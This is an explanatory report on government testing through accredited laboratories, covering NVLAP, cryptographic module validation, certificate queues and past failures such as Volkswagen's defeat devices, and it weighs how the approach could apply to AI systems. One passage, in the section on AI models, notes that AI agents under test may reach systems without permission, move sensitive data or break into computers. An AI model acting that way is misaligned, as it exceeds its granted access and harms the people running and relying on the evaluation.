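# Government testing of AI systems through accredited laboratories and fixed test suites

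## What is government testing through accredited laboratories?

Government testing through accredited laboratories is a way to check technical products before a government buys them or lets the public depend on them. A standards body or government office publishes the requirements and a set of tests. Private laboratories run the tests after an authority has formally found them competent. A government office then reviews each laboratory's report and issues a certificate if the product passed. The United States has checked encryption products this way since the 1990s.

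An agency must decide whether a system is fit for use, but vendors release more products than any single office has the staff or equipment to test. Relying on the vendor's word is risky because the vendor has a stake in the answer. Under accreditation, independent laboratories test the products, while the government controls the rules, makes the final decision, and checks the laboratories from time to time. This arrangement is hard to apply to AI because AI systems change every few months and some agencies must test them in secret, for particular missions. Whether it can work for AI depends a good deal on who does what and on how little a certificate covers.

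### The chain of roles

Six parties take part, and each can stop the process at a different point.

| Role | Its job | Who pays for its work | What it may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard-setter | Writes the requirements and tests | Taxpayers, member bodies or buyers of the standard | A proposed change to the requirements |
| Accreditation body | Finds a laboratory competent to run stated tests | The laboratories, through fees | Accreditation, at the start or later |
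| Laboratory | Tests the product and reports the result | The vendor | Work beyond its competence, or a passing result |
| Validation authority | Reviews the report and issues the certificate | Taxpayers, in some programmes with vendor fees | The certificate |
| Vendor | Builds the product and submits it | Its customers | To submit the product at all |
| Buying agency | Chooses the product and uses it | Taxpayers | A product without a certificate, or one that does not suit its needs |

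The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, runs a small programme that includes every step of testing through accredited laboratories. The programme covers security software that uses the Security Content Automation Protocol (SCAP), a family of common formats for recording computer settings and known flaws. NIST's *SCAP Accredited Laboratories* (2017) lists three companies that may test products for the programme: Aegisolve, Atsec and Leidos. Their accreditation comes from the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP), which is also part of NIST. So one agency writes the specifications, accredits the laboratories and validates the products. According to NVLAP's rulebook, *NIST Handbook 150* (Leaman and Hackett, 2020), NVLAP publishes an analysis of its relationship with NIST and other related bodies.

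The vendor usually chooses and pays the laboratory. The buying agency therefore gets its testing at little direct cost, though vendors can recover the expense in their prices. Because the laboratory's income comes from the companies whose products it judges, it may be tempted to be lenient. Two checks work against this. The accreditation body can withdraw a careless laboratory's accreditation, and the validation authority, which the vendor did not choose, reads the report before any certificate is issued.

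A laboratory can object to an NVLAP assessor who has a conflict of interest, and it can appeal any decision that goes against it. If NVLAP's chief made the decision, the appeal goes to the director of NIST, and the decision does not take effect until the director rules.

### What a laboratory must show

Accreditation bodies in many countries judge laboratories against the same document, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), known as ISO/IEC 17025. Two international standards organizations, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, wrote it together. It sets requirements for laboratories and does not define what makes a good encryption product or a good thermometer.

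A laboratory must document the education, training and experience required for each job that can affect results. It must authorize staff for specific tasks, such as changing a method or approving a report, and keep checking that they are competent.

The laboratory must also be impartial, which means it must identify risks to its objectivity and show how it removes or reduces them. ISO/IEC list ownership, shared staff, contracts and sales commissions among the possible sources of risk. Impartiality is a weaker requirement than independence. The committee behind the standard took its definition of impartiality from an earlier standard for certification bodies and removed "independence" from the list of related terms. NVLAP also accredits manufacturers' in-house laboratories, so a developer that tests its own products could hold accreditation.

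The methods must also be validated, which means showing that they are adequate for an intended use. The standard's example is a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water, which can be validated separately for human blood serum. PJLA's *ISO/IEC 17025:2017 Working Document* (2017), a checklist that one accreditation body gives its assessors, includes several ways to validate a method. A laboratory can measure a reference material with a known value, deliberately vary the test conditions to see whether the result holds, or compare its results with those of another validated method or another laboratory. If it later changes the method, it must determine the effect of the change and validate the method again if the change affects the original validation.

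Measurements must be traceable, meaning that a documented chain of calibrations connects each result to an accepted reference. For example, a laboratory checks its balance with reference weights, which a calibration laboratory has checked against more accurate ones, and so on up to the international definition of the kilogram. Every link adds some uncertainty. Where no international unit applies, the laboratory may use another suitable reference, such as a certified material or a consensus method that experts accept for the purpose.

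Finally, the laboratory must evaluate the uncertainty of its results and have a decision rule for turning an uncertain measurement into a pass or a fail. Suppose a device may draw at most L = 50 milliamps, and the laboratory measures x = 49 with an uncertainty of U = 2. The true value probably lies between 47 and 51. The device passes under the rule "pass if x ≤ L" but fails under the stricter rule "pass if x + U ≤ L", because 51 exceeds 50. Since the choice of rule can change the verdict, the laboratory must agree on the rule with its customer in advance unless the product standard already contains one.

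### How NVLAP assesses a laboratory

NVLAP is voluntary and open to commercial, university, government and manufacturers' laboratories. A laboratory applies for a particular list of tests, pays the fees and submits its management documents. Assessors who know the field review the documents and then visit the laboratory, normally for one to five days. They work from a standard checklist, examine records and equipment, interview staff and watch them run tests. The laboratory has 30 days to respond to each fault with an analysis of the cause and either evidence of the repair or, if the repair will take longer, a plan with dates.

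Most fields also require proficiency testing, in which several laboratories test the same or similar items and compare results. This is the most direct check in the process, because a laboratory with perfect paperwork can still get the wrong answer. Under Leaman and Hackett's rules, a laboratory is at fault if it misses a scheduled round or gets a wrong result on an item whose properties NVLAP already knows. NVLAP refuses or suspends accreditation if the laboratory does not correct the fault.

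NVLAP returns to a laboratory within a year of accrediting it and every two years after that. It can also make unannounced visits, and it posts suspensions on its website. But NIST's *National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program* calls accreditation "solely a finding of laboratory competence" and warns that it does not guarantee the laboratory's performance or its data.

Anyone who asks NVLAP to start a programme in a new field must identify the standards or test methods that laboratories would use, since NVLAP does not invent the tests itself. That requirement matters for AI. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, divide the work into laws, standards, assessment procedures, assessment tools and certification. They argue that legislators often write the laws but leave the middle layers underdeveloped. The European Union's AI Act, for example, can oblige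 a developer to assess a system's fairness without specifying the method or the benchmark, so two assessors may measure different things and both comply. Accreditation cannot fix this, because an accreditation body can only judge how well a laboratory runs tests that already exist.

### What a certificate covers

Testing, inspection, certification and accreditation are different activities, though people outside the field tend to use the words interchangeably. Testing determines a property of an item by a set procedure, such as the pressure at which a fire hose bursts. Inspection examines an item or installation, often with a good deal of professional judgement, as when an inspector walks through a building and decides whether its sprinklers meet the code. Certification is a formal statement by a third party that a product meets stated requirements. Accreditation concerns the organizations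 that do the testing, inspecting or certifying.

A2LA, an American accreditation body, runs separate programmes for inspection bodies, product certifiers and proficiency-test providers, each under its own international standard. It classes the firms that assess cloud services for the US government's FedRAMP security programme as inspection bodies. Some government security reviews therefore already rely more on the judgement of accredited firms than on a fixed set of tests. Defence agencies also use "accreditation" to mean an official's decision that a model or simulation is acceptable for a particular use.

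A validation authority's certificate is a narrow form of certification. It means that a specific version of a product met specific requirements on a specific date. PJLA's assessors check that each test report clearly identifies the item tested, gives the dates of the work and states that the results apply only to the items tested. If the vendor changes the code a week later, the certificate still covers only the old code. The certificate also doesn't rule out faults that the tests were not designed to find. It doesn't show that the product suits a use that was not considered when the standard was written, so the buying agency has to judge that itself.

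### AI models, AI systems and CAISI

An AI model is a trained program, in practice a very large set of numbers, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. An AI system is a model together with everything a developer builds around it, including standing instructions, filters, data sources, and tools such as a web browser. One model can behave differently inside two systems. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models. In red-teaming, people try to make a system fail or misbehave, following up whatever seems to work.

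Testing AI agents, which take actions on their own, carries an unusual risk because an agent may reach systems it has no permission to use, move sensitive data or break into a computer. A laboratory that tests agents therefore has to contain them as well as measure them. In October 2026, the US National Security Agency, NIST and other bodies issued ten practices for handling such incidents during AI training and evaluation (NSA, 2026).

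The US government's main centre for unclassified testing of AI models is part of NIST and began as the US AI Safety Institute. NIST (2025) told its staff and advisers that the Secretary of Commerce had announced plans in June 2025 to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the same day. The centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its evaluations from earlier in 2026 carry the old name.

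The new term can mislead because researchers generally reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect far beyond human ability, whereas the order applies it to AI in general. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

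The centre has been renamed, but its work has changed less. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. CAISI also assesses foreign models, including the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Its listed tasks do not include accrediting laboratories or issuing certificates. It tests models itself, and no system of accredited outside laboratories yet exists for those models. Several proposals would create one using licensed private checkers, or independent verification organizations.

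Some of the methods such laboratories would need are still in draft. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a guide to evaluating "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system.

### Classified work

Governments classify information when its release would damage national security. The United States uses three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to how serious the damage would be. Seeing classified information requires a clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation and which covers material up to a given level. The person must also need that particular information for their work, a condition called need to know, so a Top Secret clearance does not give access to every Top Secret file. The work must take place in a government-approved secure facility with controlled entry and computers cut off from the public internet.

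NVLAP accreditation confers none of these, so a laboratory could meet every requirement of ISO/IEC 17025 and still not be allowed to read the test it was supposed to run.

### Change, mission and secrecy

Testing through accredited laboratories is harder to apply to AI for three reasons. The first is that each certificate applies to a specific version of a system. Developers replace their models every few months and may adjust the instructions and filters around them more often. If testing and review take longer than a version stays in service, the certificate will cover a version that is no longer in use.

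Agencies also want AI for specific work. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), it requires agencies to adapt commercial and open-source technology for mission use and ensure that the systems they field are robust, steerable and controllable. Using the same tests for every product makes products easy to compare, but it is much less informative about whether a product can summarize intercepted messages in a particular dialect, or plan fuel deliveries when half the reports are wrong. Similarly, a nitrogen test that works in water may not work for a user who needs to test blood.

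Secrecy may be the worst fit, because accredited testing depends on publicity at nearly every step. NVLAP settles its technical requirements with the help of public workshops, announces programmes in the government's official journal, and publishes each laboratory's name, address and list of tests. An executive order of 2 June 2026 instead provides for classified benchmarking of AI models, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reports that the NSA will apply the benchmark to new models. Developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen, which makes a good score more believable, but they also cannot check whether the questions were any good. NVLAP's rules could accommodate secret tests, since it may set up special programmes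 at the request of government agencies where the subject is inherently a government function. Some of those programmes may fall outside the agreements by which other countries recognize its laboratories.

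## How does a product pass a fixed test suite in cryptography?

The US programmes for encryption products are the clearest working example of accredited testing with a fixed test suite. Such a suite is the same for every product and changes only when the standard does. NIST runs two programmes jointly with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program (CAVP), which dates from 1995, checks that a product carries out each encryption method correctly. The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) then checks the whole component that does the encrypting, called a cryptographic module. US federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive data must use modules that have passed.

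Public records make it possible to follow one product, the Go Cryptographic Module, through both programmes. The module is a software library that supplies encryption to programs written in the Go programming language. The company Geomys maintains it.

### Testing the algorithm

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is a method that turns a 16-byte block of readable data, the plaintext, into a scrambled block, the ciphertext, using a secret key. The official AES standard includes this example, in which each pair of characters stands for one byte:

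| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Key | 000102030405060708090a0b0c0d0e0f |
| Plaintext | 00112233445566778899aabbccddeeff |
| Ciphertext | 69c4e0d86a7b0430d8cdb78070b4c55a |

Only one ciphertext is correct for that key and plaintext. A product that returns anything else, even a ciphertext that differs by a single bit, has a fault.

NIST's *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program* describes how a laboratory tests a product. The laboratory sends NIST's test server a list of what the product supports, such as which key lengths. The server generates inputs to match, and the laboratory runs them through the product and sends back the outputs. The server checks the outputs and reports whether they are correct. NIST never receives the product. Anyone can practise on a free demonstration server, but only accredited laboratories can use the server that leads to a certificate.

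Some of the inputs are known-answer tests. These are fixed cases, many of them chosen to exercise one particular part of the algorithm, for which NIST has worked out the answer in advance. Other cases use random data. There is also a Monte Carlo test, which puts the product through a long chain of calculations. Celi and Hammett (2026), in *ACVP Symmetric Block Cipher Algorithm JSON Specification*, set out the steps. In the simplest version, with a 128-bit key, the product encrypts a block, encrypts the result, and carries on until it has done so 1,000 times. It then makes a new key from the old key and the last ciphertext, and starts again. It does 100 of these rounds. If E is encryption, Kᵢ is the key in round i, Pⱼ is the block at step j and Cᵢ is the last ciphertext of round i, then

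Pⱼ₊₁ = E(Kᵢ, Pⱼ) and Kᵢ₊₁ = Kᵢ ⊕ Cᵢ

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The product performs 100,000 encryptions and reports only the 100 round-end results. One wrong bit anywhere in the chain spoils the results that follow, so the test can catch faults that appear only after long use, such as memory leaks.

Still, 100,000 encryptions is a tiny sample of the 2²⁵⁶ possible combinations of key and plaintext for AES with a 128-bit key. The sample is informative because AES is a short procedure with known parts, and the test designers can aim cases at each part. It is much less informative about deliberate faults, because a product rigged to misbehave for one secret key would almost certainly pass.

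The tests also leave out some things that matter for security. Most ways of using AES on longer messages need a starting value, and in AES-GCM, a popular one, that value must never repeat under the same key. Celi and Hammett put this rule outside the scope of algorithm testing. Their tests don't check how a product pads an incomplete block of data, either.

Sometimes the tests themselves are faulty. A product signing with ML-DSA, a new digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers, sometimes has to reject a candidate signature and try again. Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 November update* (2025) reported that most of the test cases NIST had written to trigger these rejections failed to do so. A product with a bug in its rejection code could therefore have passed at any laboratory, since they all use the same suite.

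### Testing the module

A product can compute AES correctly and still be insecure if, for example, it leaves its keys where other programs can read them. The module test covers this wider set of risks under FIPS 140-3, *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules*, which has four security levels. Vendors usually aim for Level 1 with software. Hardware at the higher levels also needs physical tests, such as checks of the seals that show whether someone has opened the device.

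The Go module went to Lightship Security, an accredited laboratory. *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process* (Lawlor, 2025), a Lightship presentation, describes what happens there. The vendor freezes the code and hands over its design documents. The laboratory reviews the documents and the source code, runs functional tests, and examines how the module obtains random numbers. This takes two to four months. Lawlor warns vendors that they must meet every requirement in full.

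The laboratory then sends its report to the CMVP with a signed letter recommending validation. NIST's *Modules In Process* lists the stages that follow. NIST collects its fee and makes a quick first check, returning the package to the laboratory if it finds problems. The package then waits for reviewers, who send the laboratory a single set of comments. The laboratory answers them, running further tests if necessary. After both sides make a last check, NIST assigns a certificate number and publishes the result.

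The dates for the Go module come from NIST's *Certificate #5247* and from sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, part of a website that saves daily copies of NIST's public list.

| Date | What happened | Days until the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2025 | The module was on the list, waiting for review | 200 |
| 6 December 2025 | Review began | 116 |
| 1 April 2026 | The laboratory received comments | 15 |
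| 16 April 2026 | The CMVP received the laboratory's answers | 11 |
| 27 April 2026 | NIST issued the certificate | |

The government stage took at least 342 days, several times as long as laboratory testing normally takes. The certificate runs until April 2031, covers only version 1.0.0, and carries a caveat that it gives no assurance about the minimum strength of the keys the module generates. Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 May update* (2026) announced the certificate and reported that the next version was already in the queue.

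### Four conditions for a fixed test suite

Cryptography suits fixed tests because it meets four conditions that few other kinds of software meet together.

It has a complete specification. The AES standard defines the right output for every permitted input, so two engineers who have never met can write programs that agree on every bit. Nobody has to argue about what "correct" means. (This doesn't make AES unbreakable. If mathematicians found a weakness in it, every faithful implementation would share the weakness and still pass.)

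The product is also deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, so one run settles a test case and a second laboratory can repeat it and get the same answer. Some methods use random values, but the tester can often supply them, which makes the rest of the calculation predictable.

Cryptographic testing also has an exact test oracle, which is a means of determining the correct output. For AES, the oracle is another program that does the same calculation, and it can mark new questions as fast as the server can generate them. NIST can therefore publish its methods and even sample questions, because a vendor who has memorized the samples will still fail on new ones. The chance of guessing a 128-bit answer at random is 1 in 2¹²⁸.

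Lastly, the vendor draws a boundary around the module, and the tests apply to a fixed version of what is inside it. Lawlor advises vendors to draw the smallest boundary they can use. Even with a small boundary, the work grows quickly with the number of computers and operating systems the module has to run on. The algorithm certificate for the next version of the Go module has 3,366 rows, by Geomys's count, because the module supports so many algorithms in so many environments.

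Even in cryptography, some parts of the testing don't meet these conditions. A module needs a source of unpredictable numbers, which have no correct values to compare them with. Laboratories instead look for patterns in large samples, and they have to judge whether the source's design is sound. Geomys' laboratory asked for an extra 300 million samples before it accepted the source in the newer version.

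Much of the module test has a similar problem. A program can check whether a ciphertext is right, but a person has to decide whether a design document adequately explains how the module protects its keys, and that review is the slow part.

### How long the queue is

The wait was at its worst around 2024. *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*, by Corsec, a consultancy that helps vendors through the process, put the government wait for FIPS 140-3 modules at 647 days in October 2023 and 728 days in May 2024. The programme began accepting these modules in 2022 and had so far finished 19.

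Later estimates of the wait differ a good deal. *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* (Menting, 2025), an analyst's note from July 2025, put the wait before review at close to two years. But early in 2026 the CMVP's manager, David Hawes, told a NIST advisory board that the backlog was down to about six months, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). The last 30 validations had taken an average of 348 days.

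Most of the difference probably comes from what people counted and when. Menting wrote about hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that store keys and normally need Level 3 or 4, whereas the CMVP planned to shorten the queue through faster, focused reviews of simpler products such as Level 1 software. An average over recently finished products also lags behind the current queue, because those products joined it a year or two earlier. The Go module was on the list two months before Menting's note appeared and waited 200 days for review. Its next version joined in April 2026 and seems to have reached review in 87 days. For software like this, an estimate of two years was already too pessimistic in mid-2025 and far out of date by late 2026.

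The latest figures support Hawes. NIST's *Modules In Process List* contained 181 modules on 30 November 2026, down from the 236 that Lawlor reported in September 2025. Only 13 of the modules shown were waiting for a reviewer to start, and nine of those had entered that stage within about a month. The other four dated from 2025 and were all storage drives from SK hynix companies, so their delay is more likely due to something about those submissions than to the general queue.

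Review itself still takes months. About 70 modules on the list were under review, one of them since July, and about 50 were back with their laboratories for corrections. The vendor SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May and expected a certificate by the end of the year (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*). At the end of November, NIST and the laboratory were still resolving comments on it.

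The programme is short of government reviewers. Lawlor estimated that about 15 people run it, while 23 laboratories send them reports. The part of NIST that houses the programme lost about 89 employees in a year, though Hawes told the board that the queue had shortened "in spite of the loss". In March 2026, NIST's *NVLAP Lab Bulletin LB-163-2026* (2026) announced that NIST had stopped taking applications from new cryptographic laboratories because the CMVP lacked the resources to assess them. More private laboratories would have added testing capacity but not fixed the queue, because all their reports go to the same small group of reviewers.

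### What it costs

In 2026, NIST charges $16,000 to $19,000 to review a new module, depending on the security level, plus $3,000 or $4,000 if the report is unusually complex or poor. In October 2020 the basic fee was $8,000 to $10,000. The laboratory sets its own price and charges it separately. Menting estimated that fees, laboratory work and consultants together can easily exceed $200,000 for a hardware security module, over 18 to 30 months. Lawlor estimated that a typical Level 1 module takes about a year.

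A large vendor can spread that cost over many products. Smaller vendors can spend less by building on a module that someone else has already validated, an option Lawlor recommends considering.

### Interim certificates and the end of FIPS 140-2

In February 2024, NIST proposed a lighter review for modules that had joined the queue before that year, because its staff had more reports than they could read properly. It began processing requests in June. Vendors who chose this route would receive an interim certificate, valid for two years instead of five. *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024), by the accredited laboratory atsec, said these certificates offered "reduced assurance".

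Laboratories disagree about how much this helped. atsec wrote later in 2024 that the queue was much improved, while Lawlor concluded a year later that the measure had not significantly shortened the process. Both could be right if the interim certificates cleared old reports while new ones kept coming in.

The delays became more serious as a deadline approached. FIPS 140-3 had replaced FIPS 140-2, and agencies could use modules with FIPS 140-2 certificates in new systems only until 21 September 2026. NIST planned to move those certificates to a historical list after that date. Cloud companies that sell to the government asked FedRAMP what to do if their new module was still in the queue.

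FedRAMP (2026) gave companies three options in July. They could switch to a different module that already had a FIPS 140-3 certificate, keep the old module, or start using the new one before its certificate arrived. A company that chose either of the last two options had to record the decision as an open vulnerability. FedRAMP declined to recommend any of the three. A company could therefore have to record a vulnerability because of the certificate queue, even if no one had found a fault in its product.

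### What automation can speed up

NIST has already automated the algorithm test. The server and the product communicate using the published Automated Cryptographic Validation Protocol, which, according to NIST's *ACVP Protocol* (2024), is meant to validate products as fast as companies normally develop them. The module test is harder to automate because reviewers have had to work through hundreds of pages of documents, many in formats that software cannot search. Hawes said the eventual goal was to finish validations in days.

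A joint project of NIST, laboratories and technology companies is trying to automate the validation of cryptographic modules. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026), a draft guide published in April as SP 1800-40, presents the project's results. An earlier status report with the same title, CSWP 37B (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2025), explains the parts of the project in more detail.

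The project starts with the evidence that a laboratory must provide. FIPS 140-3 contains a long list of required items, many of which apply only to certain products. For example, tests of tamper seals are irrelevant to a software library because it has no casing. The project sorted the items by security level and type of module, so that a filter can pick out the ones that apply before the laboratory submits anything. It also specified acceptable ways to carry out the functional tests. The laboratory records its results in a structured format instead of long prose documents.

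The laboratory's software then sends the evidence directly to NIST's server, which checks it against a set of rules and immediately reports any inconsistencies. The laboratory has to fix them before the server will accept the evidence. Under the older process, a reviewer might have found the same mistakes months later and sent the report back.

The last part is the computing system. NIST's old databases and web servers could not easily support this kind of exchange, so the team moved them to a cloud service. The team also opened a demonstration server where laboratories can try the new process.

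Automation of this kind is good at checking that evidence exists, is complete and is consistent, but much less able to establish that it is convincing. A form can record that a laboratory reviewed the source code and how, but the form can be complete even if the review was careless. Celi and colleagues identified some classes of evidence that still need manual work, and NIST's *Findings and Recommendations for Future Work* describes the aim as letting reviewers concentrate on requirements that software cannot easily check. Automation should shorten the queue considerably if clerical errors cause most of the delay, but less if the hard questions do.

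The new system was not yet in regular use in the spring of 2026. atsec's *Updates on the Automated Cryptographic Module Validation Program at ICMC 2026* (2026) advertised a conference talk that April on how NIST would deploy it.

### What happens when a vendor fixes a flaw

Suppose someone finds a security flaw in a validated module and the vendor releases a patch the next day. A certificate covers only the tested version, so an agency that must use validated encryption has to choose between the certified module with a known flaw and the patched one, which is safer but has no certificate.

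NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, last updated December 2026) strongly recommends installing the patch. NIST adds that each agency must decide under its own risk policies, since the CMVP has neither the information nor the authority to decide for it. Meanwhile, the vendor should have a laboratory test the change and submit it through a faster route, which NIST reserves for published flaws and fixes that affect security. The review fee for a published flaw is $2,500, much less than the price of a full submission.

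This advice is sensible, but it means the government's experts sometimes recommend running software that its certification programme has not approved. The conflict is tolerable in cryptography partly because a patch usually changes only a little code, and the laboratory can concentrate on that code. The automation project has so far covered only first submissions. NIST says a later phase may cover submissions that only fix published flaws.

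## How well has accredited testing worked in other fields?

Encryption suits fixed tests unusually well, so it is a poor guide to how well accredited testing works in other fields. Governments have used the same approach, or a similar one, for medical software, diesel cars, voting machines and general security products. In most of these fields, correct behaviour is harder to define and vendors have had more room to influence the result. Some vendors built products to pass a known test. One laboratory could not show that it had run the required tests, and some lists of approved products were out of date. But security evaluations also found flaws in nearly every product before approval, and a certificate from one country could give a product access to the market in 21 others.

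### Products built to pass a known test

Under a 2009 law, the US government paid healthcare providers to adopt certified electronic health records. To be certified, a developer had to attest that its software met the government's criteria and then pass tests by an accredited certifier. One criterion required the software to retrieve standardized drug codes from a complete database. The Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million to Settle False Claims Act Allegations* describes an allegation that eClinicalWorks, one of the largest vendors, got through the test by typing only the 16 codes it needed into the program.

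Sixteen correct answers are informative only if they are a fair sample of all the answers the product might have to give. This test failed because the vendor knew the questions. If the full database had held 10,000 codes and the certifier had picked one at random, a product that knew only 16 would have had a 0.16 per cent chance of passing. NIST's server protects encryption tests in a similar way, by generating new inputs for each product. Drug codes would be easy to test this way because each has a definite right answer that anyone can look up.

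The government also alleged that the software kept inaccurate logs of what users did and sometimes failed to check reliably for dangerous drug interactions. The case began with a whistleblower lawsuit filed by a software technician who had worked for New York City's government, and he received about $30 million of the settlement. eClinicalWorks and several of its staff settled in 2017 without any court finding them liable, so the claims remain allegations. For the next five years, the company had to pay an outside organization to assess its software quality controls and report on them twice a year. It also had to notify customers promptly of safety problems. The government had relied on a test before sale, and the settlement added supervision of how the developer worked.

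Volkswagen installed software in certain diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit. The software detected tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running, according to the agency's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. In a laboratory, a car drives on rollers through a set pattern of speeds with nobody steering, so these inputs were enough to distinguish a test from normal driving.

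*EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reports that Volkswagen admitted installing the software in nearly half a million vehicles. The affected cars were from model years 2009 to 2015, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, so the software evaded the tests for years. Random test items would have helped less here than against eClinicalWorks. A new pattern of speeds might have confused this software, but a better version could have recognised the test from the motionless steering wheel. A more dependable defence is to measure the product in ordinary use, or in tests that it cannot distinguish from ordinary use. The EPA moved some way in that direction within days, when it told manufacturers that it was adding evaluations designed to look for such software, according to Fleet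 Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*.

Volkswagen's software responded to the emissions test procedure regardless of who ran it, so a government laboratory that followed the published procedure would have got the same false result. The EPA also runs its own confirmatory tests, so Volkswagen's success in cheating shouldn't be blamed on private laboratories.

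### A laboratory with no standard tests

In the United States, the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) accredits the laboratories that test voting machines. Congress gave it that job in 2002 and required NIST to evaluate laboratories and recommend suitable ones. An association of state election directors continued accrediting laboratories until it ended its programme. NIST's first list of recommended laboratories would not be ready before the November 2006 election, so the EAC set up an interim programme and assessed the three existing laboratories itself. One of them, Ciber, had tested most of the country's electronic voting systems, according to *U.S. Bars Lab From Testing Electronic Voting* (Drew, 2007).

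The EAC's assessor spent several days with Ciber and its partner laboratory, Wyle, in July 2006. *Interim Accreditation Independent Test Authorities (ITA) Assessment Report* (Freeman, 2006) found that Ciber had no standard test methods. It used the vendor's own tests or wrote new ones for each product. It had drawn up quality procedures the year before but did not follow them. Its reports gave too little detail to show whether it had finished the testing.

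Wyle tested the voting devices, and Ciber tested the software that combined the devices' results. A comparison of their reports showed that in some cases neither had run a required test, because each expected the other to do it. Wyle was much better organized than Ciber. Freeman found that Wyle had a working quality system and wrote reasonably complete reports, but lacked the staff to test a whole voting system alone.

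In September 2006, the EAC told Ciber to develop standardized tests and stop relying on manufacturers' test plans. *Approval to Terminate the Review of CIBER's application Under EAC Interim Laboratory* (Wilkey, 2007) describes what happened next. A second assessment in December found significant improvements but also unresolved faults. Ciber replied in January, marking several answers "TBD" (to be determined). The EAC gave it 30 more days, and Ciber sent a large set of documents in late February. The assessor was still reading them in May when Wyle announced that it had hired two former Ciber employees, one of whom had run Ciber's testing practice.

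The EAC ended the application in June 2007. Its chair told state officials that the reason was Ciber's failure to report the change in key staff, and mentioned the other faults separately (Davidson, 2007). So the EAC never formally ruled that Ciber was incompetent. The departures also show that accreditation may be a poor guide to an organization's competence in a small field, where much of the expertise can leave with two people.

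Ciber had meanwhile applied to the permanent programme, in which NIST's accreditation arm, NVLAP, assesses a laboratory before the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) makes its own decision. NIST (2008) recommended Ciber a year later and promised to publish the assessment report and Ciber's response. That October, the EAC announced in *Commission Accredits Fifth Voting System Test Lab* (2008) that it had accredited Ciber, with the added condition that the EAC would observe its testing on site.

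Assessors under the new system soon found problems at another laboratory, SysTest, which the EAC had given interim accreditation in 2006. In August 2008, NVLAP told SysTest that it had let unqualified people run tests and had not properly validated its methods. The EAC was also worried that a manufacturer had played an inappropriate part in testing its own machines, according to Route Fifty's *Lab certifying voting equipment failed to meet requirements* (2008). Assessors did return to see how the laboratory worked and found the faults, though the case could also be read as a second failure because the EAC had already accredited SysTest. Ciber did not receive that scrutiny until most of the machines it had tested were already in use.

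### Common Criteria

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and operating systems. Unlike encryption, these products have no single correct output to check, so the vendor writes a "security target" that describes the product and the protection the vendor claims it provides. An accredited laboratory checks those claims, and a government body reviews the laboratory's work. Buyers can also write a "protection profile", which sets out the requirements for a whole type of product.

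Each evaluation traditionally had an assurance level from 1 to 7. Level 1 requires basic functional testing, while level 7 requires formal mathematical verification of the design. The level measures how closely the laboratory examined the vendor's claims, but people easily mistake it for a measure of the product's security. A product that claims very little can reach a higher level than one that offers much more protection.

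The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the National Security Agency and NIST founded in 1997, runs the US programme. Since July 2002, federal policy has required systems that hold classified information or support intelligence work to use evaluated products. *Information Assurance* (2006), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined how well the programme was working.

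Much of NIAP's product evaluation was going well. NIAP officials told the auditors that laboratories found software flaws in nearly all products, and that an average evaluation led to two or three fixes. One laboratory had evaluated 90 products and found errors in the documentation of every one. Six of the seven vendors the auditors visited said evaluation had improved the way they developed software, which could benefit their other products.

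Buyers could also count on an independent check of each listed product's claims without having to arrange it themselves. Of the 18 agencies that reported using evaluated products, 15 said they had benefited, and 11 said the evaluations had helped them decide what to buy.

Mutual recognition may have been the largest gain. By February 2006, 22 countries had agreed to accept one another's certificates up to level 4. This gave US agencies a choice of 247 products, about twice the 127 on NIAP's own list, and vendors could sell in every member country after a single evaluation. The arrangement still operates. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Certified products* explains that Canada and the other members recognize one another's certificates. A certificate must come with a report on the evaluation and the security target, so a foreign buyer can see what the laboratory examined.

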